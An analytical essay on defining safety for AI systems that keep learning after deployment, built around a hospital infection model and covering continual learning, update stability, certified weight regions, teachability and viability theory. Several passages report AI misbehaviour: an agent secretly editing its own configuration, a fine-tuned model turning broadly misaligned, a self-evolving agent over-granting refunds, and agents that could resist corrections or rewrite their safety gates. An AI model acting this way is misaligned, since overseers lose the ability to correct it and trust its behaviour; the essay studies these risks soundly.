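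A more exact account of endless learning comes from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a basis, which is a set of ways to behave, such as all the possible settings of a network's weights. A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each new experience. The agent has stopped learning if, after some history h, it acts like a single member b for ever:

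agent(h, h′) = b(h, h′) for every possible continuation h′

An agent that can never reach such a point is a continual learning agent. If all the best agents for a problem are continual learning agents, it is a continual reinforcement learning problem.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that switches among ten versions, each with its own best policy. The chance of a switch is one in a thousand at each step, and the agent doesn't observe which version is active. One agent adjusted its estimates at a constant rate, while another adjusted them less and less over time. Over 250 runs, the first received more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

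The definition depends heavily on the basis. Suppose the hospital's model flags patients whose risk score exceeds a threshold, and the best threshold is always 6 in winter and 4 in summer. If the basis contains only single thresholds, the best agent has to switch twice a year, so it never stops learning. If the basis also contains rules that mention the date, the agent can settle on "6 in winter, 4 in summer" and stop learning. Both agents flag the same patients. Abel and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, and Behdin and colleagues add that changing the learning rule can have the same effect. Abel and colleagues reply that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what designers can build.

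Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis suggests that those limits will always matter. An agent smaller than its world may be unable to learn the best fixed solution and should then keep updating an approximate one. In the hospital, a model too small to remember both thresholds has to keep relearning them. A larger model could remember both but would still be too small to capture everything else that affects infections. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the task of such an agent as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information.

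Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, combine this hypothesis with embedded agency. They model an agent as a program running inside a larger computation and prove that its size always limits it. They also propose a goal for such agents, called interactivity, on which any agent that stops learning scores below the best possible. Their experiments measured interactivity by how much lower an agent's prediction error was when it kept learning than when it stopped. An agent that stops learning scores zero on this measure by definition, so the result doesn't show that a hospital should want its infection model to keep learning.

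Someone can accept any one of these ideas and reject the others. The steam governor is a process, but it never learns. The ant's navigation depends on where the ant is, whether or not its surroundings change. Emmy would still be smaller than her world even if that world never changed. Abel and colleagues define a class of problems without claiming that every real task belongs to it. The big world hypothesis can be false for a particular task. In noughts and crosses, for example, a program can store the best move for every position and then stop learning.

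### Drexler's separation of learning and acting

Drexler argues in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that the word "intelligence" covers two separate abilities. People call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An adult with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, might have great expertise but learn nothing. Healthy people always combine learning and acting, but AI developers typically separate them. They train a model on data they have gathered and filtered, test it, and then run many copies. Drexler therefore describes intelligence as a capacity, a resource for solving problems, and blames anthropomorphism for the common assumption that advanced AI will modify itself while in use.

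The amnesia example is a good objection to the claim that intelligence requires lasting learning. A doctor who can diagnose almost any disease but can't remember yesterday's patients still seems intelligent. Drexler's account of what developers will want is less convincing. He accepts that powerful agents are possible but says their value is "surprisingly small", because other arrangements are equally capable and easier to manage. Developers have since used agents widely, including on their own code.

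Separating learning from acting doesn't remove the process either. If a supplier retrains the infection model every month on data from the wards, each version is frozen, but the series of versions learns. Behdin and colleagues describe this as a series of problems, with learning ending in each one. The hospital has to decide whether its safety claim is about one version or the series. A claim about one version is easier to defend because someone can test that version before it reaches patients. Whether frozen versions are safer overall is a separate question, which has to be answered from the evidence on continued learning.

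### Fixed weights and a changing context

Language models complicate Drexler's distinction. A model's output depends on its weights and on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Users can teach it a new task by putting examples in that text, without changing any weights.

Suppose the infection model is a language model that reads the day's confirmed diagnoses along with each new patient's notes. At eight in the morning, it doesn't flag a patient with a mild fever. By noon, it has read about ten cases in which a patient with a mild fever had the new strain, and it flags the next patient with a mild fever. At midnight, the software clears the text, and the next morning the model no longer flags mild fevers.

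Whether this model is learning at noon depends on how it is described. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a function of its whole history, and Abel and colleagues see no real distinction between an agent and a policy of that kind. By their definitions, the model is the same agent at noon as it was at eight. It stopped learning before the hospital installed it if the basis is a set of weight settings, but it learned something that morning if the basis is a set of simpler rules that ignore earlier patients. Both descriptions fit the facts, and choosing between them doesn't change the chance that the model flags a patient with a mild fever.

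For safety, it matters more whether the change lasts. A model whose text is erased every night starts each morning from a state the hospital has tested. If the software saves the model's notes and reloads them the next day, small changes can build up over months, as they can in any system that keeps updating.

Even without saved notes, the hospital learns little about how the model will behave at noon by testing it with an empty context. It could test the fixed model on every possible text only in principle, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, the number of possible texts has about 4,700 digits. The hospital has to sample instead, and the sample should include long records from busy days as well as short ones from the start of a shift.

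### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Some of these disputes are about facts and others are about how to use the word "intelligence". Oldenburg and colleagues call a disagreement empirical if more data could resolve it and paradigmatic if it comes from the assumptions people use to interpret the data. They describe a spectrum between intelligence realism, which holds that intelligence is a single universal capacity, and intelligence pluralism, which holds that there are many capacities, each dependent on its context. Realists see the steady improvement in larger language models as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see it as better performance on tests that people happened to choose.

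Their spectrum doesn't match the division between property and process. They present Chollet's benchmark as an example of realist methods, although Chollet rejects universal intelligence as a goal and describes intelligence as a process. But their test for disagreements works here too. Suppose two infection models both start with a sensitivity of 80%. After a year, the frozen model's sensitivity has fallen to 60% and the updating model's to 78%. One researcher says the updating model was always the more intelligent. Another says the frozen model stopped being intelligent when it stopped learning. If they agree about every measurement and every prediction, they disagree about what "intelligence" means, and more data won't help.

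Other questions about the two models are empirical. The hospital can find out how much of the fall in performance came from new patients and how much from a new laboratory test. It can also test whether a larger frozen model would have lost less performance, which would help show how much the big world hypothesis matters for this task. Unlike the dispute about the word "intelligence", these answers affect whether the hospital should freeze its next model.

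Oldenburg and colleagues think that how researchers view intelligence also influences how they view risk. They say realists worry most about superintelligence and favour general methods of alignment and rules based on a system's capabilities, while pluralists see different dangers in different fields and favour rules for each application, as in the EU's AI Act. Oldenburg and colleagues support this with examples from the literature and accept that many researchers worry about both kinds of danger. The connection seems looser than they suggest, since someone who believes in a single universal intelligence can still want each hospital to set its own limit on missed infections.

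### An argument from intelligence to safety

The process view suggests an argument about how to define safety:

1. Intelligence is a process.
2. Nobody can characterise a process at one moment.
3. Safety belongs to what is intelligent.
4. So a definition of safety has to refer to a period of time.

Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, reasons similarly about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment in almost every situation, including very unfamiliar ones. Such an agent has to keep learning throughout its life, and its experience could gradually erase any "factory settings" for good behaviour. Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible and instead proposes "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

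The first premise is true if a process is anything that happens over time, but then it is equally true of a steam governor. If a process must involve continued learning, the doctor with amnesia is a counterexample. Minai avoids the counterexample by building autonomy into his definition, but his conclusion then applies only to autonomous agents. He replies that any useful general agent will be autonomous, and that even a robot waiter would need lifelong learning. Drexler would presumably answer that the manufacturer could retrain all its waiters together on filtered data and test them before sending them back to work. Whether that would be good enough probably depends on how quickly the restaurant changes.

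The second premise is too strong. If a bank account holds $1,000 at 2% interest and nobody deposits or withdraws anything, its balance in ten years will be about $1,219. Today's balance is enough to predict every future balance, given the interest rule and the absence of other transactions. Making the same kind of prediction for an updating system would require its weights and memory, its update rule and the data it will receive, and the hospital doesn't have next year's data. Even with all this information, the hospital might be unable to work out the result, because Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent will ever stop learning. So it is reasonable to say that a system's present state isn't enough to predict its future, but not that a process can't be characterised at one moment.

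Systems can still be compared on a single scale if intelligence is treated as a process. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) treats an agent and its environment as physical systems that continually affect each other. It defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work the agent produces for each unit of information it irreversibly processes. This has to be measured over a stated period, but the result is one number, like a car's fuel consumption.

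The third premise is false. Bridges and medicines can be safe or unsafe without being intelligent. Intelligence alone also doesn't determine how safe a system is. Suppose a hospital runs two copies of the same model, and one sends its flags to a doctor while the other orders antibiotics by itself. The copies are equally intelligent by any of these definitions, but their risks differ. Oldenburg and colleagues note that if pluralists count every successful adaptation as intelligence, the word no longer distinguishes much, and properties such as danger to other agents become more useful. Safety engineers already work with such properties.

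Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A river is a process, but anyone can measure its temperature at one moment. The argument also needs the premise that safety depends on the changing features of the system or its environment.

Many things that aren't intelligent also change over time, as do their environments. A bridge might carry 100 tonnes when it opens and lose a tonne of strength every year to rust, while the heaviest load on it starts at 60 tonnes and grows by a tonne a year as lorries get bigger. Its margin of 40 tonnes would shrink by two tonnes a year and disappear after 20 years. Engineers therefore have to define the bridge's safety over time, saying how long it will be safe, at what loads and with what maintenance. They can do this without any view about intelligence.

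### What the process view still adds

The comparison with a bridge does not hold for a system that learns. Rust only weakens a bridge, and engineers can estimate how fast. Learning can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on what it learns from. Two hospital wards might install identical models for flagging infections and have very different ones six months later because their doctors dismissed different flags. Testing the original model would not reveal the difference.

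An agent can undermine a safety claim by changing itself as well as by leaving its sandbox. Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's example of an embedded agent, might create a more intelligent successor or start other programs whose goals conflict with hers. A developer who gives an agent access to its own memory, code or test results has to account in the safety case for how the agent might change them.

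Like any other safety claim, Minai's proposal also needs to specify how often the agent may act unacceptably and over what period. "Almost always acceptable" could mean 99.9% of actions, but an agent that takes a million actions a day would then act unacceptably 1,000 times a day. The period has to be long enough for the agent's learning to affect its behaviour.

The hospital's most useful step is to test the update rule as well as the current version of the model. It could run two copies, both with a sensitivity of 80%, through six months of simulated patients. Doctors would wrongly dismiss 10% of correct flags in one simulation and 40% in the other. If the first copy ended with a sensitivity of 79% and the second with 66%, and one patient in ten were infected, they would miss 21 and 34 infected patients per 1,000, so only the first would stay within the limit of 25. The hospital would then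 need to add a maximum rate of wrongly dismissed flags to its operating conditions, and check that rate against later diagnoses.

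## Safety of systems that keep learning after deployment

If a hospital's model keeps learning after deployment, nobody can test the version that will be on the ward in six months, because it doesn't exist yet. The update rule that will produce that version therefore also has to be safe.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, writes an update rule U in a form that fits most learning systems:

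(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes and reusable procedures, and e is its recent experience. In all 17 combinations of model and agent software that the benchmark compared, the weights stayed fixed and the agents learned only by changing s. Such an agent can also change U if its stored procedures include instructions on how to learn from mistakes.

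### When a good learning rule becomes unstable

Suppose a learner adjusts a single number, w. Its loss is ½c(w − w\*)², where w\* is the best value and c is the curvature, which determines how steeply the loss rises as w moves away from w\*. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, moves w down the slope of the loss. The slope is c(w − w\*), so with a step size of 0.3:

new error = (1 − 0.3c) × old error

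At a curvature of 5, the multiplier is −0.5. Each step overshoots the best value but halves the error, and ten steps reduce an error of 1 to about 0.001. If a change in the world raises the curvature to 8, the multiplier becomes −1.4. Each step then makes the error 1.4 times as large, and ten steps turn an error of 1 into about 29. The rule is stable only while the curvature stays below 2/0.3, or about 6.7.

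The best value, w\*, is the same before and after the change. A learner frozen close to w\* would have stayed there, so the change makes only the updating learner drift away. Tests at a curvature of 5 would not have revealed the danger, because the learner does very well at that curvature.

The same arithmetic applies if the hospital's model adjusts its own threshold to keep the number of flags near a target. Suppose it raises the threshold by 0.3 points for every flag above the target, lowers it by the same amount for every flag below, and each point changes the number of flags by five. If it starts with ten flags too many, it will next have five too few, and then two or three too many. In an outbreak, more patients have scores near the threshold, so each point changes the number of flags by eight. Ten too many then become 14 too few, and then about 20 too many. A smaller adjustment per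 flag would keep these swings from growing, but the model would adapt more slowly.

Aircraft engineers met a similar problem in the 1960s. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew in both dense and very thin air. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain (how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to a deviation). Control surfaces do little in thin air, so the gain had to be high there and fall during the descent. On 15 November 1967, that aircraft, flown by Michael Adams, went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into a dive, but the controller was sustaining an oscillation and did not reduce its gain enough as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

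Besides the controller, investigators pointed to an electrical disturbance earlier in the flight and to Adams's loss of the correct heading as causes of the accident. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, control engineers who revisited the accident in 2010, stressed that the MH-96 was designed before anyone could prove that such a controller would remain stable. Later designs start from a proof of stability, but every such proof holds only under certain conditions. For the learner with a step size of 0.3, the curvature must be below 6.7. A developer who relies on such a proof has to add its conditions to the system's operating conditions and monitor whether they hold.

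### The case against freezing

Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a system to avoid such failures also carries risks. The world will change anyway, so a fixed policy will either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, which has its own risks. They make this argument in reply to the objection that developers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, list its failures and establish limits on its performance before release.

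They limit their position to what they call measurable deployment, in which a system can't find the best possible policy but still receives a trustworthy signal of how well it is doing. They accept that a program that has solved draughts has no reason to keep learning.

Two commercial cases show that continued learning can work on a large scale. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. It learns from whether people accept its suggestions, and each update cycle takes one and a half to two hours. After Cursor introduced this kind of learning, the system made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

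These are commercial gains, not safety results. A programmer can accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw, and that would still raise the acceptance rate. Cursor's frequent updates also make testing harder. At one update every two hours, a safety test that took a day would be 12 versions out of date when it finished. Lyft started more cautiously, alternating between the old and new policies in live use to compare their effects before it adopted the new one worldwide. Its engineers acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

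Behdin and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an agent had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there while the pendulum's joint gradually rusted. One agent kept learning throughout a run of 250,000 steps. For comparison, they saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran each saved copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning. On the rusting one, the copies got worse because they had not learned to push hard enough, while the learning agent stayed close to its best performance. The same pattern held on average over 30 runs.

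This is good evidence that a frozen policy can become outdated even if someone replaces it regularly. But the rust built up gradually, the reward was always correct, and the experiment measured performance without setting any limit on harm. A hospital's signal is less reliable, because its doctors' dismissals may be wrong and it doesn't automatically learn which unflagged patients were infected. Behdin and colleagues warn that a deteriorating sensor can corrupt what a system learns. The hospital would have to test some unflagged patients before its model came close to meeting the conditions of their argument.

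### The case for freezing

Behdin and colleagues are right that a frozen model's test results go out of date as the world changes, and an updating model's results also go out of date because the model itself changes. A frozen model is also easier to investigate if something goes wrong, because the hospital can load the same version, enter the same patient's readings and see what it does. To reproduce an updating model's behaviour, the hospital needs the weights and memory from that moment. To find out how they arose, it also needs the earlier feedback in the right order.

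In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) consider this a particular problem for open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. A small early difference can greatly change how such a system develops. They mention a report that an agent program called OpenClaw had scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and that its user noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. This second-hand anecdote doesn't show how often such things happen, but it shows why saved copies and records of each change matter.

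Further training can also damage safe behaviour that an earlier test had confirmed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without telling them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate educational purpose.

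The researchers chose harmful training data, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary updates have this effect. GPT-4o is also an old model now. The result matters because the damage spread far beyond the subject of the training. If the hospital retrains its infection model on one kind of patient and tests it only on those patients, it may miss a change in the model's behavior on other patients.

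An agent's safety can deteriorate even if its weights stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shao, Ren and colleagues, examined agents that improve themselves by changing their model, memory, tools or workflow. Some became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security weaknesses when they created or reused tools. In one scenario, a customer-service agent became too ready to give refunds, without any malicious training, because its memories associated refunds with satisfied customers.

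A system can also lose safe behavior while learning a harmless task. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained an agent to cross a four-by-four grid of ice without falling into a hole, then trained it on a second grid with holes in different places. It learned the second grid perfectly, but the share of runs that avoided the holes on the first grid fell from 100% to 10%. With a standard method that discourages changes to important weights, the share fell only to 60%. In another game, the retrained agents chose unsafe moves in about 7% of the dangerous positions, but their usual routes didn't pass through those positions, so a test that followed only those routes would have missed the problem.

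Freezing a model is not always safer than letting it update. Suppose a frozen infection model causes 45 missed infections a year above the hospital's limit while the hospital waits for a new version. An updating model causes only five excess misses in 19 years out of 20, but a bad update causes 600 in the other year. The updating model averages about 35 a year, so a hospital that considers only the average would choose it. A hospital that has promised to stay within a limit every month would have good reason not to, because the updating model's bad year is far worse.

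The hospital could also let a copy of the model learn in the background and install the result only after testing it. Behdin and colleagues object that outside control over retraining limits learning to what people know, while the system itself might find a better time or direction for an update. That limit is a real drawback in a fast-changing market, but it seems worth accepting in a hospital that can test a new version within a week.

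### Keeping updates inside a certified region

If testing every update is too slow, a developer can try to limit what any update can do. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, propose calculating a safe region of weights in advance. The region T contains the current weights, and for every setting θ′ in it:

average of φ(θ′) over the original task ≤ δ

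The score φ measures bad performance, such as the share of wrong answers, and δ is the limit on φ. The model can learn from any data by any method, as long as its weights stay in a region where φ does not exceed δ. If an update would take the weights outside that region, the software moves them back to the nearest point inside it, a step called projection.

To make the calculation feasible, the researchers use a box-shaped region, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Suppose the infection model flags a patient with reading x if wx + b is at least 4.5, and currently w = 2 and b = 0. Infected patients have a reading of 3 and uninfected ones 1.5, so their scores are 6 and 3. If w can vary from 1.8 to 2.2 and b from −0.5 to 0.5, an infected patient's score can't fall below 1.8 × 3 − 0.5 = 4.9, and an uninfected patient's can't rise above 2.2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.8. Every model in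 the box therefore classifies both kinds of patient correctly. If a training update would raise w to 2.6, the software sets it to 2.2 instead.

For a neural network, the software carries such ranges forward from layer to layer. In deep networks the ranges become wider than necessary, so the calculation may leave the early layers almost no room to change. In the tests with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the models fixed and retrained only a final layer that classified text. These tests are far from certifying the continued training of a whole frontier model.

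The developer also has only a sample of patients from which to calculate the region. For a score between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require:

worst average score in the region ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

N is the number of test cases, and β is the accepted chance that the sample misleads the developer. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% sure that no model in the region misses more than 20% of infected patients. With 1,000 infected patients in the test, the worst model in the region can miss at most 16.1% of them. The current model missed 18%, so the hospital can't certify even a region that contains only that model. If the hospital tested 4,000 infected patients and found the same miss rate, the current model would just pass, but the hospital could allow almost no change to it.

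A smaller safe region can be more useful than a larger one. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a model confined to an ordinary safe region reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. When the researchers used some data from that task to decide which weights to leave free, average accuracy rose to 73%. The guarantee holds whatever data arrive later, but how much the model can learn depends partly on whether its developers foresaw what it would need.

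Anisimov and colleagues adapted the method to agents that choose actions. Their version, SafeAdapt, starts from a list of every position in which some move is unsafe. It then finds a region of weights for which the agent's most likely move is safe in every listed position. Suppose a position has three safe moves and one that leads into a hole. If the safe moves have a combined probability above 3/4, at least one of them has a probability above 1/4 and the unsafe move has a probability below 1/4, so the most likely move is safe. In general, if a position has M safe moves, their combined probability has to exceed M/(1 + M) to guarantee this.

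The proof requires a finite number of positions and moves, at least one safe move in every dangerous position, an original policy that already passes the test, and an agent that always takes its most likely move. Under these conditions, SafeAdapt kept every run on the first ice grid safe, and the agents still learned the second grid perfectly. On larger grids, the agents stayed safe on the first task but did slightly worse on the second.

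The guarantee covers only the first grid, so an agent could avoid the old holes and fall into the new ones without violating it. The infection model's box has the same limitation. Suppose a new strain gives infected patients a reading of 1.5, which used to mean that a patient was uninfected. No model in the box gives these patients a score above 3.8, so every model in the box misses the new strain. Raising w to 3 would bring their score to 4.5 and detect the infection, but projection would return w to 2.2. Projection would therefore prevent the correction the hospital now needs, even though the certificate is still valid for the old disease.

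The hospital has to notice such a change and collect new diagnoses before it can recalculate the region. A certified region of weights also doesn't limit an agent's notes or tools. The method is therefore best for behaviour that the developer wants to keep whatever else changes, but it can't replace a check on whether that behaviour is still enough.

### Staying correctable

Some researchers would rather protect a system's ability to accept new corrections than a fixed list of behaviours. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call this ability teachability. They focus mainly on agents that can modify how they learn. Such an agent is teachable if it can still take in new human information and use it in its decisions after any series of changes to itself that its controls permit under stated conditions. The information may be a correction,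 a new constraint or a different goal.

A system can keep learning and still not meet the definition. An agent might give less and less weight to human corrections while it continues to learn from rewards. It might lose the ability to represent a concept that people want to teach it, or start rejecting changes that would make it easier to correct. Any of these could happen without the agent wanting to resist people, because they improved its performance on its main task.

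Testing a system's current behaviour can't reveal how teachable it is. Two copies of the learner with one adjustable number, w, behave identically today if they have the same value of w, even if one uses a step size of 0.3 and the other 0.003. At a curvature of 5, one correction halves the first copy's error but reduces the second's by only 1.5%.

To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues suggest giving a system a fixed batch of corrections and seeing how much it changes. The hospital might show its model 50 infected elderly patients it had missed and test it on 1,000 others. Suppose in January this raises sensitivity among the others from 62% to 72%. In July, the model again starts at 62%, but the same 50 corrections raise it only to 64%. The model has become less able to learn from corrections. Even if it now flags all 50 patients it was shown, it has mostly memorised them as exceptions.

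Wang and colleagues therefore propose two gates for every change an agent makes to itself. The change must maintain or improve performance, and it must keep teachability above a minimum. If the hospital had required the 50 corrections to raise sensitivity by at least five points, the second gate would have rejected the changes that led to the July version. The agent also must not be able to rewrite the gate, or it could lower the minimum whenever a change failed. The researchers suggest placing the gate in protected software or hardware, or requiring outside approval.

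They also propose reserving some capacity for future corrections, so that ordinary training can't use it up. They accept that this reserve may reduce performance and compare it to a safe braking distance. How much to reserve depends on how quickly systems lose teachability in practice, and their experiment is only weak evidence of that. They trained one copy of a small classifier until the total size of its updates reached a fixed limit, and another until its total was 2.4 times as large. They then gave both copies the same limited correction and measured how much each improved on new cases.

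| Measure | Training stopped at the limit | Training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 91.7% ± 0.4 | 91.5% ± 0.5 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 36.9% ± 5.8 | 37.0% ± 5.3 |
| Gain from correction, in percentage points | 0.50 ± 0.39 | 0.44 ± 0.33 |

Accuracy barely changed, and the gain from correction fell by 0.06 percentage points, or 11.8%. That is a difference of six answers in 10,000, and the uncertainties are more than five times as large. Wang and colleagues don't explain what the ± figures represent. If they are standard deviations over repeated runs, the two ranges overlap almost completely. The difference could still be real if nearly every pair of runs showed it, but we can't tell that from the averages alone.

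The classifier also didn't modify how it learns. It only trained for longer, which is a much simpler process than the one the paper warns about. The paper describes the experiment as a toy illustration and doesn't claim that it validates the idea for frontier systems. Its better evidence comes from earlier research on loss of plasticity, in which neural networks became less able to learn after long training. That research makes gradual loss of teachability plausible but doesn't show that agents will sacrifice teachability to improve their performance.

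Current agents benefit somewhat from correction. In *Continual Learning Exam*, agents worked through 120 professional tasks, each with five successive assignments. Giving them feedback on a failed assignment and one more attempt raised the share of assignments completed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the feedback. The best agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, still completed only 47.7% of the assignments. To measure a change in an agent's teachability, researchers would have to give it comparable corrections early and late in its deployment and compare the gains.

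### Who decides which corrections are right

Teachability measures how far a correction changes a system, so it is good for safety only if most corrections are right or someone can reverse the wrong ones. For example, the more teachable the infection model is, the sooner wrongly dismissed flags will lead it to overlook elderly patients.

Wang and colleagues describe teachability as a relation between a learner, a teacher and an environment that supplies corrections. They also suggest learning channels that only supervised corrections can use. These channels help keep out unwanted teachers, but someone still has to choose the supervisors and settle their disagreements. A supplier might want one model for all its customers, while a hospital wants its own doctors' decisions to count. If both can correct the model, each may undo the other's changes.

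For missed infections, the hospital can use later laboratory results to check many of the doctors' corrections. It could let the model learn from a doctor's dismissal of a flag only after a test confirms that the patient was uninfected. If doctors dismiss 100 flags and 30 of those patients turn out to be infected, waiting for the tests would keep the 30 wrong dismissals out of the training data and leave the 70 correct ones. The delay is worthwhile unless the disease is changing so fast that the results arrive too late to be useful.

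Many corrections have no such test. Two doctors may agree that a patient is infected but disagree about whether finding the infection is worth an invasive examination. To choose between their corrections, the hospital has to decide what it wants, which it can't do through an experiment on teachability. It needs a named person or committee with the authority to approve such corrections, and saved versions of the model so it can undo bad ones.

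### Estimating the risk of later versions

Even with good teachers and a protected gate, the hospital has to decide how long to rely on a safety claim. Sheth and colleagues argue that safety should refer to a system's future outputs and to what an observer knows when estimating their risk. They define the risk at time t of a later output A as:

Rₜ(A) = expected harm from A, given what the observer has learned by time t

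The output is acceptably safe at time t if this estimate is no higher than a limit, ε. A safety certificate fails if the estimate is within the limit for one future output but above it for a later one. Suppose the hospital expects in January that its model will miss 22 infected patients per 1,000 in March and 31 in December. If the limit is 25, the hospital can accept the model for March but not for December.

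Both estimates in this definition use what the observer knows in January, so the hospital can already foresee the problem and end its claim before December. A surprise is more dangerous. In January the hospital might expect 22 misses per 1,000 in December, then raise that estimate to 34 by November after seeing how the model has learned from dismissed flags. The formal condition for a failed certificate doesn't cover this case, although Sheth and colleagues are clearly worried about such surprises. Covering it would require comparing estimates of the same month's risk made at different times.

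Under their definition of open-ended AI, an observer who stops learning about the system will always find some later output harder to predict than an earlier one, but an observer who has seen more of the system's history can predict its later outputs better. Whoever assesses the system therefore has to keep studying it. Unpredictability alone doesn't make the system dangerous, since a program that endlessly invents new chess puzzles may be harmless.

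The hospital could reasonably give each safety claim an expiry date and end the claim sooner if the model changes a lot. It might reassess the model every three months, and also whenever a monthly rerun on the same 1,000 old cases gives a different answer for more than 20 of them. If 35 answers had changed after one month, the hospital would suspend learning and return to the last approved version while it investigated. It would also keep checking the model on current patients, because a new disease wouldn't appear in the old cases.

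## Safety as continuing fit between system and world

By one definition, a system is safe if and only if it and its environment continue to fit each other. A hospital that reassesses its infection model every three months, for example, is checking whether the model still suits the ward. Elysium Intellect, a company seeking investors, called this "continuity of fit" in its March 2026 essay *What “Safe” Means for a System That Never Stops Updating*. The idea is much older than the phrase, and its clearest versions come from cybernetics, biology and mathematics.

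"Fit" has at least three meanings here. It can mean that a system accurately tracks a changing world, that the system survives, or that harm to people stays within limits. The infection model would track the world if its estimates of who is infected stayed accurate, survive if the hospital kept renewing the contract, and keep harm within limits if it missed at most 25 infected patients per 1,000. A system can fit in one sense but not another. For example, a hospital might renew the model's contract for years because it is cheap, even as the model misses more and more infected patients.

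### Essential variables and structural coupling

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave an early and fairly exact account of fit in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He called behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables within physiological limits. Di Paolo (2006) describes these variables as quantities strongly linked to survival, such as body temperature and blood sugar. Ashby wrote that blood sugar should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. If it falls below about 0.07%, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into sugar. If it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, and the liver takes sugar out of the blood.

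Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within limits. He rejected the simpler test of whether the animal responds correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" would mean only what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. A kitten that walks into a fire gets burned, and one that sits too far away stays cold. An experienced cat moves nearer or further as the fire changes, so its skin stays at a comfortable temperature.

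An animal can pass this test without learning anything. Shivering is inborn, and it warms the body unless the cold is too severe. An AI system that no longer learns can likewise fit a changing environment if its fixed responses cover the changes that occur.

Fit also depends on both the system and its environment. Sweating cools the body only if the surrounding air can take up more moisture. Ashby points out that two systems can each be stable alone but unstable when connected, so a hospital can't establish that a model fits its ward by studying the two separately.

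The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela took this idea further with the concept of structural coupling. An organism and its surroundings repeatedly trigger changes in each other, and over time the structure of each comes to suit the other. On their account, every living organism is adapted because it is still alive, and none is better adapted than another. That may work for biology, but it gives a hospital no standard to apply. Suppose the doctors learn which of the model's flags to ignore, the model learns from their dismissals, and after a year they rarely disagree. The doctors and the model are then closely coupled, but they would agree just as often if both had begun to miss infections in elderly patients.

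### Staying within limits

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which studies how to keep a changing system within limits. It starts with a set K of acceptable states and the choices available in each state. The viability kernel contains every state in K from which at least one sequence of choices keeps the system in K forever.

A system can be within its limits but outside the kernel. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake beside farms, where the lake has to stay healthy and the farms have to stay in business. From some states that meet both conditions, even the most severe controls can't prevent one of the two conditions from failing later.

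Suppose a disease is gradually changing, so the hospital's model misses 2 more infected patients per 1,000 each month. A new version would reduce the misses to 15 per 1,000, but it takes three months to arrive, and the ward has too few nurses to check everyone in the meantime. If the hospital misses 21 this month and orders now, it will miss 23 and then 25 before the new version arrives, which keeps it within its limit. If it misses 23 this month, it is still within the limit, but it will exceed it even if it orders now, because it will miss 25 and then 27 while it waits.

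*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes how to calculate the kernel by repeated trimming. If the hospital has no order under way, the first pass removes 24 and 25 misses, because next month's misses will be 26 or 27 whatever the hospital does. The next pass removes 22 and 23, because they lead to 24 or 25 with the new version still two months away. The kernel therefore contains 21 misses or fewer. At 19 the hospital can still wait a month, but at 20 or 21 it has to order at once, so an alarm set at the limit of 25 would go off too late.

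The kernel depends on what the hospital can do. If it could call in enough nurses at a day's notice, it could recover from any state within the limit, and the kernel would extend to 25.

The kernel describes what the hospital could achieve with good choices, while forward invariance depends on the rule it actually follows. A set is forward invariant under a rule if a system that starts in the set and follows the rule never leaves it. If the hospital starts anywhere in the kernel and its rule is to order a new version as soon as misses reach 20, misses will never exceed the limit of 25. If its rule is instead to wait until misses reach 22, they will eventually exceed the limit from the same starting points.

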